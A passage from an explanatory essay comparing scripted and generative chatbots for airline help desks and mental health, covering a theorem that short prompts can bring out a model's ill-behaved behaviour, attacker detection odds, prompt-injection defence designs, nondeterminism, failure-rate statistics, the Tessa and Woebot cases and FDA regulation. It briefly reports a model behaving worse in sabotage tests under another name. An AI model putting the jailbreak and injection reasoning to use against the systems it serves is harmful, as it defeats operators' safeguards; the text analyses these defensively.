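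The proof treats the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved part, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone has typed anything. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. The theorem makes five main assumptions:

- The model's distribution splits into two such parts, with α greater than zero.
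- The ill-behaved part stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt. Its average score is never above some negative number γ.
- The two parts remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. For text that P₋ produces, each new sentence is more likely under P₋ than under P₊, by an average of more than β on a logarithmic scale.
- Every sentence has a true score for the behaviour in question.
- The model's parameters are fixed, so only the prompt can change its behaviour.

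Under these assumptions, for any small positive number ε, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The reason is that a prompt changes the balance between the two parts. After a prompt s, the odds that the model is continuing as its ill-behaved part are

α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Each sentence that is more typical of the ill-behaved part multiplies those odds, so a few sentences can outweigh a very small α. Wolf and colleagues estimated that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 for models in the Llama family, and that β is between 5 and 20. If log 1/α is 24, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.8, so three sentences would be enough. If further training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about 0.7 more sentences.

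Other common defences also increase the length of the prompt a user needs, but they don't remove the danger. A system prompt adds an amount proportional to its own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and make good behaviour more likely, so the user has to write more. If the system generates n replies and sends the best one, the user needs an extra (log n)/β sentences, which is less than half a sentence for 100 replies when β is 10.

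The theory fitted the paper's experiments with Llama 2 fairly well. One chat model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, and a default system prompt delayed the change by about one more sentence. But the behaviours tested were attitudes, such as how agreeable the model was, and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

The popular summary leaves out the second assumption, which is strong. If a model ignored its prompt and gave a forbidden reply once in every million attempts, the behaviour would have a non-zero probability, but no prompt could make it more likely. Real models respond to their prompts, and Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that models represent good and bad behaviour separately. But a rare mistake about a refund may be a random slip rather than a sign of a persistent bad character that a prompt could bring out.

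Defenders of trained models can also reply that we can know a prompt exists and still know little about how hard it is to find or how likely an attacker is to be caught. The formula shows that the prompt can be short, so the main difficulty is finding it. Attackers have no direct access to the ill-behaved part, although Wolf and colleagues got similar results with an approximation of it. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

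The chance of detection can matter a great deal. Suppose each attempt works with probability p, and the airline detects a failed attempt with probability d and closes the account. The chance that the attacker succeeds before getting caught is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt to talk an airline's system past its limits has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of being detected, and the airline blocks the accounts it detects, an attacker has about a 2% chance of succeeding before being blocked. An attacker with unlimited attempts and no risk of detection would eventually succeed. Blocking accounts protects the airline much less if the attacker can open new ones or practise on the same model elsewhere, and anyone can rent most commercial models.

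The theorem is about what a model writes, so it doesn't apply to an action that code has made impossible, such as a refund that the airline's gate blocks.

### Fixing the plan before reading

A gate needs rules, and a general assistant may do too many different things for anyone to write a rule for each. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a broader principle: once a model has read text from an untrusted source, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current kinds of language model, so they describe six designs that limit what the agents can do.

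| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, but a user may still get the wrong action chosen |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
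| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Supply a false value |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and any text-reading models | Change the contents of a call |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the deletion |

The action selector is the closest to a script and works much like CALM's list of commands. The planning designs are more flexible. Suppose a customer writes, "Move my flight to the day before my conference. The dates are in the email I've forwarded." Before opening the email, the model plans four steps: find the date, look up flights, ask the customer to confirm one and change the booking. Instructions hidden in the email can't add a step that sends the customer's passport details to a stranger, because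 the system will run only the steps in the plan.

CaMeL, a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the model write its plan as a computer program. The program can store a value from the email under a name such as conference_date and pass it to a tool without the planning model reading it. The program can also branch, for example by leaving the booking unchanged if the email gives no date.

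The guarantee covers which actions the system takes, but not all the information it uses in them. An email could still contain a deliberately false date, and the system would then offer the wrong flight. The customer might notice at the confirmation step, although Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

This protection prevents the agent from completing some tasks. It can't follow a request such as "Read the organiser's email and do whatever it asks", because nobody can plan the steps before reading the email. The plan is effectively a short script that a model writes for a single request, and like any script it can't handle situations it wasn't written for. This should matter little for an airline's help desk, where the request and the booking usually determine the steps, but it would matter much more for an assistant that works through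 somebody's inbox.

Planning first also doesn't protect against a dishonest customer, because the system bases its plan on the customer's own message. The airline would still need its gate to stop an undeserved refund.

Context minimisation helps stop users from talking a system into promises it shouldn't make. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and tries to manipulate it into offering a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's message. The model then writes its reply from the query's results, so the manipulation can't affect the price it quotes.

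The airline could announce its refund decisions in the same way, using only the booking record. A customer's arguments couldn't then lead the model to promise money. But its message also couldn't take into account that the customer's mother was ill, so the model would lose much of its advantage over a template.

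## What can be known about behaviour before release

An airline would rather discover a persuasive trick or a badly judged reply in its own tests than in a customer's complaint. How much it can discover before release depends on what it wants to know, because people use the word "predictable" for three different properties:

- A system is repeatable if the same input always produces the same output.
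- It is foreseeable if a person who knows it well can say roughly what it will do with a new input.
- It is verifiable if somebody can prove that it stays within a given limit for every possible input.

A system can be repeatable, verifiable or predictable without being all three. The roll of an ordinary die isn't repeatable, but anyone can verify beforehand that it won't be a seven. A cryptographic hash function turns a file into the same short string of characters every time, but nobody can predict the string without running the function. An old friend's answer to an invitation may be easy to predict, even if the wording changes each time.

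| | Repeatable | Foreseeable | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Yes, if its databases also return the same results | Its exact words, once somebody knows how it will label the message | The order of steps and the list of possible sentences |
| Model at temperature zero | In theory, but often not on a shared server | Roughly, for familiar kinds of request | Almost nothing about what it writes |
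| Model behind a gate | No more than the model alone | Roughly, and exactly for actions the gate refuses | Every rule the gate enforces |

Designers can foresee different things about a script and a language model. Tessa's designers knew exactly which sentence would follow its question about good qualities, but they didn't foresee that a user would receive it right after saying she hated herself. With a current language model, they could be fairly confident of a sympathetic reply to that message without knowing how the reply would be worded.

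### Why identical requests get different replies

A language model's replies vary partly because the system draws each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. If p(w) is the model's probability for token w, then at temperature T the system samples from

p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ_v p(v)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over every token v. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they were. At T = 0.5, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token, so "temperature zero" means always choosing that one.

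This ought to make a model repeatable, but commercial services still give different replies to identical requests. Berkowitz's *Defeating Nondeterminism In LLM Inference* summarises an explanation that Horace He and collaborators at Thinking Machines, an AI company, published in September 2025. It starts from the fact that computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum can change the answer slightly. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1.

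In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, He's team attributes variation in a language model's replies to the load on the server. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the rounding in the calculations behind one customer's reply. The change is usually far too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token. Many engineers blamed the processors, which do thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time, but a language model's calculations are usually arranged so that the order doesn't matter.

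Morph, a company that sells a code-editing model, gives figures from this work on its page *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). A thousand identical requests produced 80 different outputs. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all the outputs matched. Morph puts the overhead of full repeatability at about 34%.

An airline might accept the drawbacks of running its system at temperature zero so that engineers investigating a complaint could rerun the conversation and see the same mistake. But repeatability doesn't make mistakes rarer. With ordinary sampling, a customer might get an undeserved refund by chance, whereas at temperature zero the customer's wording determines the result, and anyone who copies that wording in the same circumstances gets the refund too. Testing one phrasing also reveals little about how the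 system will respond to the next customer, who will phrase the request differently.

### Proof and testing

For some limits, an airline doesn't need to test phrasings. Suppose only the gate can call the refund function, and it does so only when the airline's records show that the customer has passed the identity check and the refund is due. Then no text the model writes can lead to a refund unless the records show both. This short proof is similar to the path check on a state machine. It doesn't use the model's parameters, so it holds at any temperature and for any model, including one the supplier substitutes later. It does assume that the code works as written and that the records are right.

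The Woebot trial used both code and prompt instructions to limit what the system could say. Ordinary code enforced the list of banned words, so the company could prove that none of them would reach a user. But the rule against medical advice was only a line in the prompt. Nobody can list every sentence that would count as medical advice, so the researchers could only read replies and judge them. Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users and saw no violations. Afterwards, Campellone and colleagues had two reviewers check each of the 2,207 generated replies and found no failures.

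Zero failures in a sample doesn't mean a failure rate of zero. If each reply independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 2,207 replies, 3/n is about 0.14%, so the absence of failures in the trial is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 1,400 failures per million replies. The true rate may be much lower. To show that it was below one in a million, the team would have needed about three million replies without a failure.

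Even the 0.14% bound is too low, because the replies weren't independent. They came from at most 81 people, and a person who gets one odd reply is more likely to get another. Three of the trial's four undesirable replies went to the same user in a single session. Applied to users instead of replies, the rule of three gives a bound of about 3.6%, so as many as one user in 28 might have encountered a failure within two weeks. The reviewers may also have missed some failures. If they caught only 80%, the bound per reply would rise from 0.14% to 0.17%.

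The bound applies only to users like those in the trial, which excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or who planned or intended to do so. A bad reply could do the most damage to these people, and some of them would use such a chatbot if it were on general release. The bound also doesn't apply to attackers, who search for failures instead of running into them by chance. And it applies only to the version the team tested, so a company that changes its model has to start counting again.

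The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found that few studies of earlier chatbots had made safety a main outcome, largely because scripted content left little room for unpredictable and harmful output. This is a good reason not to check thousands of transcripts for sentences outside the script, but testers still need to check whether the approved sentences go to the right people.

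### Tessa's upgrade

Evidence about one version of a system can mislead people about the next, as happened with Tessa. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team that built it, said that by design the scripted version "couldn't go off the rails", according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023). But in 2022 Cass (formerly X2AI), the company that ran Tessa, made what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade", which included a question-and-answer feature that let a generative model write new replies.

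Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, had heard that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was closing its helpline and promoting a chatbot called Tessa. In May 2023, she asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its suggestions included resources for "healthy eating habits", and when she asked for more detail, it told her she could lose one to two pounds a week. It recommended eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

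*NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reported that NEDA at first dismissed the complaint and later deleted its statement. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots. The next day, Fortune (2023) still described Tessa as programmed with a limited number of responses, relying on the word of Tessa's creator.

The two organisations disagree about whether NEDA had approved the change. Rauws said it was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have agreed to it. Both statements could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody explained to NEDA what this one did.

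A similar dispute concerns an earlier reply, from October 2022, in which Tessa told the head of another eating disorders charity to choose healthy snacks over a bag of chips. Rauws said the reply came from the prewritten script and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it. A dated copy of the approved script, with a record of every later edit, should have been enough to settle the matter.

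The upgrade changed how Tessa produced some of its replies but not its name or purpose, so people had little reason to suspect that the old evidence no longer applied. Supporters of scripts could put more emphasis on how much easier a script makes it to detect such a change. NEDA could have sent Tessa the same hundred questions every night, and any sentence in its replies that was not on the approved list would have shown that something had changed, without anyone having to judge whether the sentence was harmful.

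Silent changes are much harder to detect in a system that was generative from the start, because new wording is normal. The operator has to compare failure rates instead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would need to check about 2,300 replies from each version.

NEDA could also have prevented the harm without detecting the change, by using a filter to block any sentence that wasn't on the list. The filter would have had to be outside Cass's control, because a supplier that can replace the system that writes the replies can presumably remove the filter too.

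### Responsibility for what a chatbot tells people

A company may have to pay for its chatbot's wrong replies, whether they were scripted or generated. An example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares while looking for a flight to Toronto. It replied that travellers could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. The reply included a link to a page stating that the policy didn't cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at the ordinary fare and applied for a refund, which Air Canada refused.

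Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. Rivers rejected this because the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one page against another. He found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, with $650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

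The ruling is weak evidence about language models because Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of program its chatbot was. The reply could have come from a model or from an out-of-date script. When Moffatt complained, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, which fits either explanation.

Rivers applied a standard of reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable may depend on the method. A company with a script can compare each sentence about refunds with its written policy, so it would have little excuse for a contradiction. If the system generates its replies, the company can't read them in advance and would have to show reasonable care through its tests, its monitoring and any checks on what the model wrote. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and Rivers didn't need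 to decide in this one how much testing would be enough.

### Approval of mental health chatbots

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide that question in advance for software that treats or diagnoses an illness. In 2021, Woebot's makers received the agency's Breakthrough Device designation for a postpartum depression treatment. The designation can speed up a review but isn't an approval, and the makers eventually gave up trying to satisfy the agency. In April 2025, they announced that Woebot's app would close on 30 June, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

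Alison Darcy, the company's founder, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. This had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, Aguilar (2025) reported in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, a newsletter from the health news site STAT. The FDA had also given no guidance on how to test products built on language models. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* offers a second explanation, a broader preference for more adaptive, generative systems.

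Woebot's closure is evidence against the idea that a script makes approval easy. A company can prove that a script contains only approved sentences, but the FDA also wants evidence that the treatment works. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), an FDA briefing for its advisers, notes that many people in mental health studies improve on a placebo. Trials therefore usually compare the product with a convincing imitation that lacks the treatment. A scripted chatbot needs that kind of trial as much as a generative one does.

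The same briefing describes a "predetermined change control plan" for updates, in which a manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and how it will keep them safe. It can then make those changes without a new application each time. For software that adapts, the FDA would look at the limits on automatic updates, how the company monitors performance afterwards, and whether it tells users about the change. If Tessa had been subject to such a plan, Cass would have had to describe the generative feature beforehand or apply separately to add it.

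FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss a hypothetical language-model therapist that doctors could prescribe to adults with depression. The *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that they were more comfortable using it for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe ones. They wanted independent investigators to run good trials over a substantial period, and suggested a one-tap button to connect patients to further help. Several also thought the label should identify the underlying model, which would at least make a change of model visible.

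Fortune (2025) reported that the founder of Yara, an AI therapy app, had shut it down because he thought it too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems. He doubted that a model trained first on internet text and only then to behave in a certain way was the right basis for something with so much influence over people. The company was also out of money, but he said his doubts had made him reluctant to approach an interested investor.

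In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess the risk of all kinds of generative devices, what to require before they go on sale and how to monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The agency concedes that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", and proposes assessing devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes two stages. A device would first take an exam covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and how well its abilities carry over to different groups of patients. It would then have to perform well in realistic conditions, perhaps by running alongside doctors without affecting their decisions. The standard might be the performance of a median clinician.

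This approach accepts some failures, and the FDA asks whether it could tolerate more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. By the rule of three, a company needs about three million replies without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. A company can seldom collect that many before release. A popular product might produce them in a week, but some of the failures would then happen to patients.

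Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA's paper doesn't say how much scrutiny each level of risk would require. The FDA says manufacturers must evaluate the finished device, even if another company supplies the model. It also asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to the supplier's updates, whether through contracts or technical controls. NEDA had the same problem with updates made by Cass, the company that ran its chatbot.

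None of this is policy yet. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments, and Covington thinks formal rules could be months or years away. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) found that the agency's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries at the end of September, none of them a generative product for a mental health condition. There may be another route to patients, however. *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (Yesil Science, 2026), a brief second-hand account, describes the government as letting medical AI reach patients first, with proof of safety to come later.

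### Predicting a colleague

Supporters of trained models can object that proof is an odd standard for a conversational system. People often predict their colleagues well without a list of the sentences those colleagues might say. They expect an honest accountant to refuse to hide a loss, even if the accountant has never faced that request. If training gives a model a stable character, an airline could predict its behaviour in the same way, including in situations that no script covers. The FDA's comparison with doctors relies on a similar idea, since a medical exam also samples a tiny part of what a doctor will face.

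The analogy with a colleague works best for foreseeing behaviour and doesn't help with verifying it, because nobody can prove that a colleague will never steal. It also depends on what people know about other people. Someone who passes a medical exam almost certainly has ordinary sense that the exam never tests, because nearly all adults do, but a model can pass without it. A colleague also stays much the same person under a different job title, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one of Anthropic's sabotage tests when the story gave the AI another name.

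Good behaviour in tests isn't enough to show that people can predict a model from its character. Researchers would have to test the predictions themselves. They could give people the published description of a model's character and some sample conversations, then describe new situations and ask for the probability that the model will do a particular thing in each. The forecasters would have to commit themselves before anyone ran the model. A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score,

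B = (1/N) Σᵢ (qᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of situations, qᵢ is the forecast probability for situation i, and oᵢ is 1 if the model did the thing and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an airline's model correctly refuses 95% of undeserved refunds. Someone who forecasts a 95% chance of a correct refusal every time, without reading the cases, gets a Brier score of 0.0475. That excellent-looking score reflects only the model's average. If knowing the model's character lets people pick out half of the failures in advance, with no false alarms, their score can fall to about 0.024. That improvement would be evidence that they can foresee what the model will do, and the airline could use their forecasts to decide which requests to send to a person.

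The situations would need to differ from the model's training examples, since the evidence is mixed on how far good behaviour carries over to new situations. They should include long conversations, pressure from dishonest customers and different names for the assistant. The forecasts would also have to stay accurate when the developer releases a new version, since the airline would otherwise be relying on what it knew about the old one. Serious failures are the hardest to cover this way, because one that happens once in 100,000 conversations will probably not appear among a few hundred forecasts.

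Before release, an airline could take 200 awkward requests from old complaints and ask its experienced human agents to forecast how the system will handle each one. If their forecasts are no more accurate than those of someone who knows only the system's average success rate, the airline has learned roughly how often the system goes wrong, but not which customers it will go wrong with.
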